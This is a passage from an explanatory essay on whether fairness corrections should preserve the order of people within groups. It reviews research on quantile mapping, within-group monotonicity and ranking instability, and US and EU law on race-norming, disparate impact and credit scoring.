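| Level 2 | 0.346 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 69.3 | 0.908 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Listing 1 | 0.165 | 0.919 | – | – |
| Listing 2 | 0.035 | 0.921 | – | – |

Level 2 and the two listings came close to parity by this test, and the listings had less error. Rosenblatt and Witter then picked 40 Black men at random and plotted how their ranks changed from one predictor to the next. The full model and both listings ranked the men identically, but the rankings from the three levels differed greatly from the full model's and from one another.

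Both listings preserve order by design, so the stable part of the plot was certain in advance. The only finding is that the three levels are unstable, and Silva disputes what that instability means.

One of Silva's objections is that Level 1 in this experiment differs from the one Kusner and colleagues proposed. Their version uses only features that the protected attributes don't affect, and they concluded that no feature in the law-school data qualifies. Rosenblatt and Witter considered such features virtually non-existent in practice, so they used every feature except race and sex. That approach is fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was meant to improve on, so the resulting order is not evidence about counterfactual fairness.

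Silva also questions whether the full model's order is worth preserving. First-year grades are hard to predict from these data. In three random samples of 40 Black students, Silva compared the full model's ranking with the students' actual grades and found a poor match. The ranking from quantile mapping matched the grades just as poorly. So agreement with the full model is weak evidence that a predictor ranks the better students first.

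Silva says the levels should be expected to produce different orders because each method uses different information. This explanation is incomplete for the plotted group. The 40 men all have the same race and sex, so the full model, Level 1 and Level 3 can rank them only by LSAT scores and undergraduate grades. If the models are linear, the order depends only on the relative weights of the two in each model.

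Even a moderate change in the weights can make such a plot look chaotic. Suppose the two features are normally distributed and unrelated within the group, with equal spread. If one model weights them equally and another gives one of them twice the weight, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.95. The models still rank about 10% of pairs in opposite orders, or 80 of the 780 pairs among 40 men. Rosenblatt and Witter don't report a rank correlation, so it is hard to tell how severe the reordering was.

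### What could explain Level 3 and Level 2

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, Level 3 should have ranked the 40 men exactly as the full model did. Its residuals still differed between groups ($H$ = 84.6 for LSAT scores and 10.8 for undergraduate grades), which may help explain why it didn't.

Some difference could remain even if the regressions were exact. The test compares ranks, so it can detect a difference between groups whose residuals have the same average but differently shaped distributions. If the regressions had separate terms for race and sex but none for their combinations, the average residual for a subgroup such as Black men could also differ from zero. Neither possibility would explain the change in order, because the weights would still match those of a full model with the same terms.

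Incomplete training would explain it. Rosenblatt and Witter fitted their models with Adam, an algorithm that approaches the best weights in many small steps. If training stopped too early for the models that predict each feature from race and sex, the residuals would still contain part of the gap in LSAT scores between groups. The final model could then give LSAT scores extra weight because they partly revealed race, which helps predict the recorded grades. This would fit Level 3's error of 0.908, lower than the 0.918 in both other studies. Training could also have stopped too early for the full model or the final stage of Level 3.

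These are possible explanations, but differences in how the studies prepared or split the data could also account for some of the gaps in error. Comparing the weights on LSAT scores and undergraduate grades in the full model and in Level 3 would show whether they differ as this explanation predicts, but the paper doesn't report those weights.

Level 2's different order is also surprising if its causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues assume that undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades are related only through knowledge, race and sex. Within a group, the best prediction of a student's first-year grades is then a constant plus a multiple of their expected knowledge, so ranking students by expected knowledge should give the same order as the best unconstrained prediction. The full model might differ slightly because it is linear, while the assumed relationship between knowledge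 and LSAT scores is curved.

A large disagreement suggests that a single knowledge factor doesn't describe these students well, or that the estimates of knowledge are noisy. Level 2's error suggests the same. Level 2 and Listing 1 both remove differences between groups, but Level 2 is less accurate, so it seems to also lose useful information about individuals.

Rosenblatt and Witter repeated their experiments on loan-default records and artificial healthcare data, and report that the results supported their original findings. The healthcare data are the more informative test because the researchers generated them from a known causal model, so a wrong model couldn't explain any reordering. The paper doesn't include the rankings from these experiments, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison of all six predictors.

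## When is the original order itself unfair or unreliable?

An order-preserving correction keeps whatever mistakes the original order contains. If bias or chance has put two women in the wrong order, they stay in that order even after the correction closes the gap between women and men.

### When one cut-off per group is enough

Goethals and colleagues prove when a biased order does no harm. Suppose each person has a fair probability $p$ of a good outcome, which nobody can observe, and a score $S$ from a model trained on biased data. The best fair decisions accept everyone whose fair probability is above some threshold $\tau$ and reject everyone else. Separate cut-offs on the biased scores can reproduce every one of these decisions if and only if, for any two members $i$ and $j$ of the same group,

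$$p_i < p_j \quad \text{implies} \quad S_i < S_j .$$

Suppose Clara and Dina are in the same group, and Clara has the higher fair probability but Dina has the higher biased score $S$. If the threshold $\tau$ lies between their fair probabilities, the fair decision accepts only Clara. Any cut-off on $S$ low enough to accept Clara also accepts Dina. If no pair in the group is in the wrong order, there is always a cut-off on $S$ that accepts the same members as $\tau$ does.

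The theorem has "<" in the main text and "≤" in the appendix. The "≤" version would allow a model to give the same score to two people with different fair probabilities, and no cut-off could then separate them. Goethals and colleagues avoid this by assuming that scores are continuous, so that exact ties are negligible.

In the income example, the fair probability is years of education divided by 50, and the model lowers women's scores by 10%. With $\tau = 0.3$, the fair decision accepts everyone with more than 15 years of education. Applying a cut-off of 0.3 to the biased scores would require more than 16.7 years from women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 0.27, 90% of 0.3, brings the requirement back to 15 years. The same adjustment works for every $\tau$ because the bias lowers all the women's scores by the same proportion.

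Men and women have the same distribution of education in the example, so an employer can lower the women's cut-off until the acceptance rates match, without needing to know the size of the bias.

### A penalty that only mothers pay

Now change the example so that the model lowers only mothers' scores by 10%.

| | Years of education | Fair probability | Biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 16 | 0.32 | 0.288 |
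| Childless woman | 15 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

With $\tau = 0.31$, the fair decision accepts the mother and rejects the childless woman. No single cut-off for women can do this. A cut-off below 0.288 accepts both, and one between 0.288 and 0.300 accepts only the childless woman.

With the biased scores as the reference, Definition 8 requires the childless woman to stay ahead, which preserves the bias. A mother with 16 years of education ranks below every childless woman with between 14.4 and 16 years. If education is spread evenly from 10 to 20 years among both mothers and childless women, about 14% of mixed pairs are in the wrong order. Quantile mapping would equalise women's and men's scores without changing the order of any of these pairs, and it would also compensate childless women for a penalty that was never applied to them.

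*Parenthood Penalty in Russia* (2025) cites research suggesting that mothers may lose pay and jobs because employers expect them to be less productive than childless women. Studies of fathers more often find no penalty, or even a premium. A model trained on pay and employment records that reflect these patterns could therefore put men in the wrong order too, by ranking fathers above equally able or abler childless men.

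In *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, Favier and Calders describe another way bias against women can harm some men. A hiring model that favours men may have to infer an applicant's sex from the text of a CV. It may then rank a man who refers to himself as "he" above a man who writes "I", because only the first reveals his sex. A fair correction would move the second man up relative to the first.

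Bias can also create a difference between equals. In another of their examples, religious people who speak two languages and religious people who speak three have the same fair chance of earning a doctorate, 3%. Because academia is biased against religion, their recorded chances are 1% and 2%, respectively. Definition 8 forbids new ties, so it would wrongly keep the trilingual group ahead.

Favier and Calders use the theorem to criticise earlier proofs that separate cut-offs are the best fair method. Because those proofs measure performance on the biased data, they assume that the data order each group's members correctly. Favier and Calders call the conclusion tautological.

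Goethals and colleagues' check on a reordering has the same problem, because it uses the AUC, which compares scores with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against mothers, a method that moves mothers back to their proper places can lower the AUC. An analyst then needs evidence of the bias that doesn't come from the records, such as a comparison of mothers' pay with their output.

Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, argues that past admissions decisions can distort the order of applicants within a racial group for another reason. A college that may not consider race but still wants to admit a minimum number of students from under-represented minorities has an incentive to favour applicants of every race who resemble those minorities. In 2006 the University of California, Los Angeles, was under a state ban on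 affirmative action and faced protests over low Black enrolment, and it redesigned its admissions process. Zitzewitz finds that its decisions shifted within groups as the theory predicts. A model trained on those decisions would learn the shifted order, even if nobody applied a fairness correction to the model itself.

### Higher scores, lower chances

Where reliable outcomes exist, an analyst can test an order against them. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, propose a criterion called within-group monotonicity. Among members of the same group, people with a higher score must not be less likely to be qualified than people with a lower score. In symbols, for every group $z$ and any two scores $a < b$ that occur in it,

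$$P(\text{qualified} \mid \text{score } a, \text{group } z) \le P(\text{qualified} \mid \text{score } b, \text{group } z).$$

Definition 8 compares corrected scores with earlier scores. This criterion compares scores with people's qualifications, so it can show that the reference order is wrong.

A calibrated classifier can fail the test because calibration covers everyone with a given score, while the test covers each group separately. In an example from Okati and colleagues, with a value filled in here for its one free number, the applicants are split equally among three scores, and half of those at each score are women.

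| Score | Qualified women | Qualified men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The last column matches the scores, so the classifier is calibrated. But if an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.4, it turns away women with a 40% chance of being qualified and interviews women with a 20% chance. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 treats men even worse, since the employer then turns away those with a 60% chance and interviews those with a 20% chance.

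In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified overall but less likely to be qualified within every group. This can happen when group membership influences both people's features and whether they are qualified.

### Repair by merging scores

Okati and colleagues repair a classifier by merging scores, so that everyone who had one of those scores gets the same new one. If the employer in the example merges 0.4 and 0.5 into a new score of 0.45, 50% of the women and 40% of the men with that score are qualified. At 0.3 the figures are 40% and 20%, so both groups now pass the test.

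The order of merging matters. An obvious procedure starts at the bottom and merges neighbouring levels whenever one group fails. Women fail between 0.3 and 0.4, so the procedure merges those levels. In the merged level, 30% of the women and 40% of the men are qualified. Only 20% of the men at 0.5 are qualified, so men now fail and the procedure merges everything. All applicants end up with a score of 0.4, so the classifier is useless.

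The aim is to pass the test with as many separate levels as possible. Checking every way to merge neighbouring levels soon becomes impractical, since 40 levels allow about 550 billion combinations. Okati and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The algorithm works upwards from the lowest levels. For each possible top block of levels, it keeps only the best way to divide the levels below, on the condition that no group has a higher qualification rate in the next block down than in the top block.

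In the example, there are three possible top blocks:

- If 0.5 stands alone, no division works, because men fail whether the block below is 0.4 alone or 0.3 and 0.4 together.
- If 0.4 and 0.5 form the top block, 0.3 can stand alone below them, which leaves two levels.
- If all three scores form one block, only one level remains.

The algorithm therefore chooses the two-level solution. For $n$ levels, the number of steps grows with $n^3$ times the number of groups. Merging only neighbours also ensures that nobody moves ahead of someone who had a higher score. Without that restriction, finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

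The repair creates ties, so it satisfies only the weak version of order preservation relative to the original scores. It also leaves some people in the wrong order. After the merger, women who originally had 0.4 and have a 20% chance of being qualified still rank above women with 0.3, who have a 40% chance. The classifier passes because the women from the old top level raise the average of the merged block. Okati and colleagues write that the repair ensures fair treatment for all members of a group, but this is true only if nobody can distinguish the people within a merged block.

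Calibrating the scores within each group would also ensure monotonicity, but merging score levels often can't achieve that calibration. If women and men are equally common at every level, and women are always less likely to be qualified than men with the same score, then women will also be less likely to be qualified than men in every merged block. Even so, the classifier may already rank the women correctly among themselves, and the men too.

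### The Census test

Okati and colleagues used records of about 3.2 million people from the US Census to measure how common violations are. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 100,000 people and used another 50,000 to sort its scores into calibrated levels. They defined groups by citizenship, race, gender or disability. They counted a person as exposed if members of the same group at some higher level were less likely to be qualified than those at the person's own level.

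With 15 levels, more than 30% of non-citizens were exposed, but almost nobody born in the United States was. Across the whole population, the risk was below 5% with up to 10 levels and above 12% with 40. Finer scores usually make a classifier more accurate, so some of that accuracy may come with more ordering errors within small groups.

In this test, the researchers took random pools of 100 people and drew up the shortest lists expected to include five qualified candidates. The lists were slightly longer with the repaired classifier than with the original, so the employer would have to interview a few more people. The researchers argue that this moves the burden of a poor classifier from applicants to the employer.

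Okati and colleagues use employment as a proxy for qualification throughout, and they call it imperfect. A qualified person may be out of work because she is studying, ill or caring for children. If employers discriminate against some non-citizens more than others, the repair will adjust the scores to match that discrimination.

Sampling error may also account for some of the exposure. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the 50,000 people, spread evenly across the levels, and its true chances rise steadily from 0% to 100%. Near the middle of the range, two neighbouring levels would appear in the wrong order about 11% of the time with 15 levels and 39% of the time with 40. Small groups and scores with many levels would produce apparent violations even if the true order were correct. The experiment gives good reason to check small groups, but its percentages are probably not exact measures of unfairness.

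### How often close scores swap

Chance affects individual scores as well as group averages. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that a data set records only one of several ways events could have turned out. A student with a 60% chance of passing an exam might pass or fail, and a model trained on one outcome would give people slightly different probabilities from a model trained on the other. There is no obvious reason to prefer either model.

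The effect on order depends on the size of the lead. Suppose retraining shifts each score at random with a standard deviation $s$, independently for each person. Both the old and the new scores contain this error. If an analyst knows nothing else about two women, the chance that a lead of $d$ points turns into a deficit after retraining is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2s}\right).$$

The table shows the result for $s = 2$ points.

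| Lead in the original model | Chance that retraining reverses it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% |
| 3 points | 23% |
| 5 points | 11% |
| 10 points | 0.6% |

Swaps may be rarer in practice, because retraining tends to move similar people's scores together. A developer can check by retraining the model many times and counting how often each pair changes order.

Knowing how many pairs ordinary retraining reverses would also help readers interpret a measured tau. If retraining reverses 5% of the pairs in a group and a fairness method reverses 6%, the method adds little reordering.

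*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models that judge pairs of answers, uses the Bradley–Terry model to explain why the size of the lead should count. In this model, the chance that one candidate beats another is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their strength. The stronger candidate wins 55% of the time when $\Delta = 0.2$, so a reversal is ordinary noise, but 98% of the time when $\Delta = 4$, so a reversal strongly suggests that the judge made an error. Measures that count all pairs equally, such as Kendall's tau, give too much weight to close pairs because they treat the reversal of a one-point lead and a 40-point lead alike.

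### Evidence that rankings are unstable

*Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that determine which applications admissions staff read first, using four years of data from a selective American university. Under any one admissions policy, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%. More than half of the top places therefore went to people who could have missed them if minor choices in building the model, such as how to sample the training data, had been different.

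Lee and colleagues also found that removing race from the data made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. Their main figure covers the whole list, so we can't tell from it how many swaps were between members of the same group. But it suggests that a single run of such a model gives a poor reference order near the cut-off. Silva found that the law-school model barely matched students' actual grades, which is a reason to doubt even a stable ranking.

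In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that relying on one model means that some patients' diagnoses depend on a random seed, the number that starts a model's training. Even when equally good models agree on a diagnosis, it can be wrong.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It argues that the number of equally accurate models matters less than how far their predictions overlap. Even many such models may disagree much less than worst-case calculations suggest. Each developer therefore has to measure instability rather than assume it will match what was found in admissions.

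### What a tolerance would do

The criterion can allow for noise by protecting only leads above some tolerance $t$. With $s = 2$, a tolerance of just over 5 points would exempt every pair with more than a 10% chance of swapping. If women's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, that is about 19% of pairs. A correction could reorder those pairs but would have to keep the other 81% in order.

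A tolerance should let people with nearly tied scores change places without requiring their scores to be equal. Suppose three women score 60, 56 and 52, and the tolerance is 5. The first two are nearly tied, and so are the last two, but the first leads the third by 8 points. Requiring equal scores for every near-tie would give all three the same score and erase that lead. Sorting scores into fixed bands can also separate near-ties, such as 54.9 and 55.1.

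Okati and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance to their criterion, so that a group's qualification rate may fall by up to a set amount as scores rise. They say their algorithm needs only a small change to handle this, but the changed version compares only neighbouring score levels. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would accept rates of 50%, 46% and 42%, although the rate falls by 8 points from the first level to the last. A correct version would have to compare all the levels.

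When two women compete for the last available place with predicted scores of 60.1 and 60.0, a tiny change in either score can reverse their order. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* proves that, except in trivial cases, a ranking without randomness can't be stable under small changes in predictions. An "uncertainty-aware" ranking assigns places by lottery, with odds that reflect the uncertainty in the predictions, so a tiny change in a score changes the odds only slightly. Such a lottery can preserve order by giving the higher scorer a better chance of a place, but some draws will put the lower scorer ahead.

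The right tolerance may differ between groups. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) built 900 versions of models that predict long-term unemployment from German administrative records. They found that modelling choices can affect how uncertain the predictions are for groups defined by gender and nationality. If scores are noisier for foreign women than for German men, a single tolerance could preserve many score gaps caused by noise among the women and ignore real gaps among the men.

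Broden and colleagues cite later work by Rosenblatt and Witter, who found that refusing to decide uncertain cases lowers the overall error rate but leaves disparities in outcomes between groups.

### Which groups to use

Whether an order is right within groups can also depend on how a university defines those groups. Researchers increasingly define groups by combining attributes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, describes four groups (Black men, white men, Black women and white women) and measures disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest groups.

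Separate quantile mapping for such groups can reorder people of the same race. Suppose the four groups are equally large and their scores are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Group | Original scores | Mapped by race | Mapped by race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20–60 | 30–70 | 40–80 |
| Black men | 40–80 | 50–90 | 40–80 |
| White women | 40–80 | 30–70 | 40–80 |
| White men | 60–100 | 50–90 | 40–80 |

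If a Black woman scores 50 and a Black man scores 60, mapping by race alone gives her 60 and him 70, so he stays ahead. Mapping by race and sex gives her 70, because she is three quarters of the way up her group's range, and gives him 60, because he is halfway up his. She overtakes him, even though everyone keeps their place within their own combination of race and sex.

In this example, 37.5% of the pairs of a Black man and a Black woman change order, always in the woman's favour. Mapping by race avoids this but leaves a 20-point gap between the average woman and the average man.

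No formula could keep the order within each race and also equalise all four groups. To preserve the order among Black applicants, a correction must apply the same increasing function to all their scores. If Black men and Black women start with different distributions, their distributions will still differ afterwards. The university has to decide whether the gap between Black men and Black women comes from bias. If it does, changing the order within race is part of the remedy, and it was a mistake to protect that order.

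Splitting groups further can correct some bias within them. In the earlier example, an employer could treat mothers and childless women as separate groups. With $\tau = 0.31$, the employer would accept the right people by using a cut-off of 0.279 for mothers and 0.31 for childless women. But the employer would need to know who is a mother, and the same problem would recur if the penalty varied among mothers.

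Smaller groups also make quantiles less reliable. The estimated quantile of someone in the middle has a standard error of one percentage point in a reference sample of 2,500 people, and 10 percentage points in a sample of 25. On a scale from 40 to 80, a 10-percentage-point error moves the corrected score by 4 points. This can put many members of a small group on the wrong side of a common cut-off, even though their order within the group stays the same. Finer groups also tend to reveal more disparity. In *Stairway to Fairness*, measured unfairness between groups generally grew as the researchers divided users into more groups.

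Splitting a protected group by the wrong attribute removes differences that the score should measure. If an employer treated women with 12 years of education and women with 16 as separate groups and mapped both groups' scores to the same distribution, the extra four years would no longer count. Motherhood and education both divide women into groups with different scores, and the scores alone can't show that one difference comes from bias and the other from qualifications.

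## Is it lawful to score people by their rank within a group?

In American hiring, it is unlawful to score a test by people's rank within their race or sex, because a 1991 statute forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs based on either. This rules out quantile mapping and separate cut-offs, the simplest corrections that preserve the order within each group. A group-blind model avoids explicit differences in treatment, but Lipton and colleagues found that it can change the order within a group. The law therefore restricts corrections that preserve this order more than some that may not.

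The difficulty comes from two rules that can conflict. One prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of an attribute such as race. The other prohibits disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that excludes more of one group and that the employer can't justify as necessary for the job. An employer whose test rejects most Black applicants risks a disparate-impact claim, but raising Black applicants' scores to avoid that claim risks a disparate-treatment claim.

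### Percentiles within racial groups

The US government once used within-group quantiles on a large scale. Public employment offices gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and used the results to decide whom to refer to employers. This history comes partly from *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* by Gottfredson, a critic of the practice. By 1980 the US Employment Service had concluded that the tests helped predict performance in nearly all jobs. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below.

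The Service therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Offices referred applicants in order of percentile and did not tell employers which group each applicant belonged to.

The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the two sides agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a scientific committee had reviewed it. The National Research Council published the review in 1989. Its chapter on scoring, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, called the conversion "without question race-conscious" but recommended that some adjustment continue.

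The committee's main argument was that the tests predicted performance only modestly, with an average correlation of about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. A weak test with a single cut-off wrongly rejects a larger share of the good workers in the lower-scoring group. In a study of 136 working carpenters, a cut-off would have rejected 15% of the good white workers and 50% of the good Black workers. The second figure is based on only 16 people, but any imperfect test produces this kind of disparity when one group's average score is lower.

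The committee also calculated that if offices referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, they would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Using within-group percentiles would raise that figure to 20% and lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. Even Gottfredson accepts that if the aim is racial parity, within-group scoring loses less predictive power than any other race-conscious method. Chzhen and colleagues' later proof is consistent with this.

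She objects that the scheme helped the wrong people. The committee justified it by pointing to able workers with low scores, but an order-preserving adjustment benefits a group's high scorers first. She is right that such an adjustment can't identify able workers at the bottom of the list. But those at the very top would usually have got referrals anyway, so the people who gained were mostly those ranked just below them.

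The committee also objected on practical grounds that applicants didn't know their percentiles came from different comparison groups, which it called deceptive. It further objected that those groups consisted of people already in jobs, who can differ from the applicants for a particular job. When the committee applied the conversion to workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that half of the non-minority workers passed, the median pass rate among minority workers was 55%. Converting scores with a poorly matched reference sample can therefore preserve the order within each group without equalizing pass rates.

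As a compromise, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw scores or the within-group percentiles. In its example, an employer asks to see four of ten applicants. The employer would see three white applicants and one Black applicant under raw scores, one white applicant and three Black applicants under percentiles, and six people under the combined plan. All three lists consist of the top scorers from each race, so they all preserve the order within each race.

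### The 1991 ban

Congress ended the practice two years later. According to Gottfredson, the sponsors of a civil rights bill were struggling to deny that it would impose quotas, and public pressure led them to accept a ban on score adjustments. Under section 2000e-2(l) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2011), employers selecting or referring applicants for a job or promotion may not "adjust the scores" of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

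The table applies this wording to corrections of an employment test.

| Correction | Order within groups | Position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile mapping by race or sex | Kept | Unlawful, because it adjusts scores |
| Separate cut-offs by race or sex | Kept | Unlawful, because the cut-offs differ |
| Random changes to decisions by group | Often broken | Unlawful, because they alter results |
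| Repair of each input by group | Sometimes broken | Unlawful for test scores, unclear for other inputs |
| Group-blind model trained with group data | Sometimes broken | Unsettled |

The ban has no exception for an employer who preserves the order within each group, or for one who can prove that a test understates women's ability. It doesn't cover age or disability, although other statutes protect people on those grounds.

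How far the ban applies to machine learning is uncertain because the statute doesn't define an employment-related test. A model that scores answers to a questionnaire looks like one, while a model that scores CVs is a less obvious case. However, an employer gains little by arguing that a CV score isn't a test, because the general prohibition of disparate treatment would still apply to a group-specific adjustment.

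The other uncertainty is whether a developer who uses race or sex during training, but then scores everyone with the same formula, has "adjusted" the scores. Older cases about paper tests give developers some support. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a police department gave candidates a 25-part exam and then counted only nine parts, chosen partly to reduce the gap between racial groups. A federal appeals court allowed this because the county scored every candidate in the same way. Yet dropping 16 parts can easily change the order of two candidates of the same race.

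In 2001, a federal appeals court allowed Chicago's fire department to treat scores within a band as equal. Banding creates ties, so it violates Definition 8, but it applies the same rule to everyone's scores. The court added that banding would be unlawful if an employer adopted it to make Black candidates' scores look higher.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether New Haven, Connecticut, could throw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because almost all the candidates in line for promotion were white. The Court ruled five to four that this was disparate treatment, which is allowed only if the employer has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The majority reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't discard the test to get a different racial balance either.

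*Certifying and removing disparate impact* includes these 118 firefighters' scores in its test data. Its repair method is supposed to help organisations avoid disparate impact, but a city that promoted people on exam scores repaired by race would violate the 1991 ban.

*Ricci* doesn't settle whether group-blind models are lawful. The majority said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models on old data and then fixes one formula for all future applicants can reasonably claim to be designing a test. That claim is weaker if the developer keeps retuning the model on the applicants it ranks. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on either situation.

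### Ranking pupils within schools

Admissions fall under different statutes from employment. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions programmes that considered applicants' race, so a university that ranked applicants within racial groups would almost certainly lose in court. Title IX covers sex discrimination in admissions to public universities but exempts admissions to private undergraduate colleges. A public university that used quantile mapping to equalise Alan's and Clara's scores would be at serious legal risk, while a private undergraduate college might not be.

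Texas ranks pupils within their schools. It adopted its top-ten-percent rule in 1997, after a federal appeals court stopped its public universities from considering race. The flagship campus in Austin has since tightened its own threshold to the top 5% for students entering in autumn 2026.

The rule differs legally from separate cut-offs by race because an applicant's own race never affects the result. A Black pupil and a white pupil with the same rank at the same school get the same decision. Attending a particular school isn't a protected attribute, so courts don't apply the strict test they use for racial classifications.

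A neutral rule can still be unlawful if officials adopt it to disadvantage a racial group. Parents made that argument against a selective high school in Virginia, which had reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each local middle school. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. The Justice Department took a stricter position in July 2025, when it issued guidance warning organisations with federal funding against choosing areas or institutions mainly for their racial composition. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it makes a new rule modelled on the Texas one riskier if the officials who adopt it say its purpose is racial balance.

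### Where disparate-impact policy stands

Disparate-impact law is still in force in December 2026, but the federal agencies responsible for enforcing it have largely stopped doing so. This weakens one of employers' main reasons for equalising scores, while the ban on adjusting them remains.

The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, in the same act that banned score adjustments. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democratic critic of the policy, there were reports by September 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would stop investigating complaints based only on disparate impact.

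The strongest challenge came on 9 June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the office relied on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed and ignored how the majority reconciled the two rules. The opinion doesn't change the law, and employers can still be liable, as Crowell & Moring advises in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

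Other agencies moved the same way:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The federal government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its own regulations on 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reports. These guidelines, from 1978, explain how an employer can prove that a test is related to the job.
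- The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August, as reported by Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Its timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The agency has sent the proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the official method for defending a test, but employers could still be liable because both the claim and the defence are in the statute. Workers and state agencies can still sue, and some states and cities are adding rules of their own.

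### Credit

American credit law restricts within-group scoring, even though it has no ban aimed at test scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other attributes, and its main regulation, Regulation B, bars lenders from considering race or sex when they assess applicants. Lenders generally may ask for this information only for certain purposes, such as mortgage reporting. A statistically sound scoring system may include age, however, as long as being 62 or over doesn't count against an applicant.

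The Act has one exception that can resemble a separate cut-off, the special purpose credit programme, which lets a lender help a group of people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. In June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its guidance on setting up these programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). In August seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

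The CFPB has also changed Regulation B itself. In November 2025 it proposed removing disparate-impact liability, limiting the programmes' use of race and sex, and narrowing the rule against discouraging applicants. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the changes on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), whose organisation represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a widening legal battle. Neither a win nor a loss for the plaintiffs would make quantile mapping by race lawful in ordinary lending. The suits matter more for group-blind models, because disparate-impact liability gives lenders a reason to look for a model that rejects fewer minority applicants.

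### The European Union

EU law has no direct counterpart to the 1991 ban, but it contains the same conflict. Its equality directives prohibit direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Member states may take "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, within limits that the EU's Court of Justice has set.

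Those limits are a problem for quantile mapping in hiring. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided that someone considered the man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference in qualifications was too great. A correction that automatically moves women past men with higher scores looks much like the Swedish rule. An employer could argue that the original scores were biased and that the corrected ones measure qualifications better. The Court did not have to address that argument in either case.

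The Court ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. A directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, also stops lenders from using sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they assess whether someone can repay, so they can't map borrowers' scores differently for each ethnic group.

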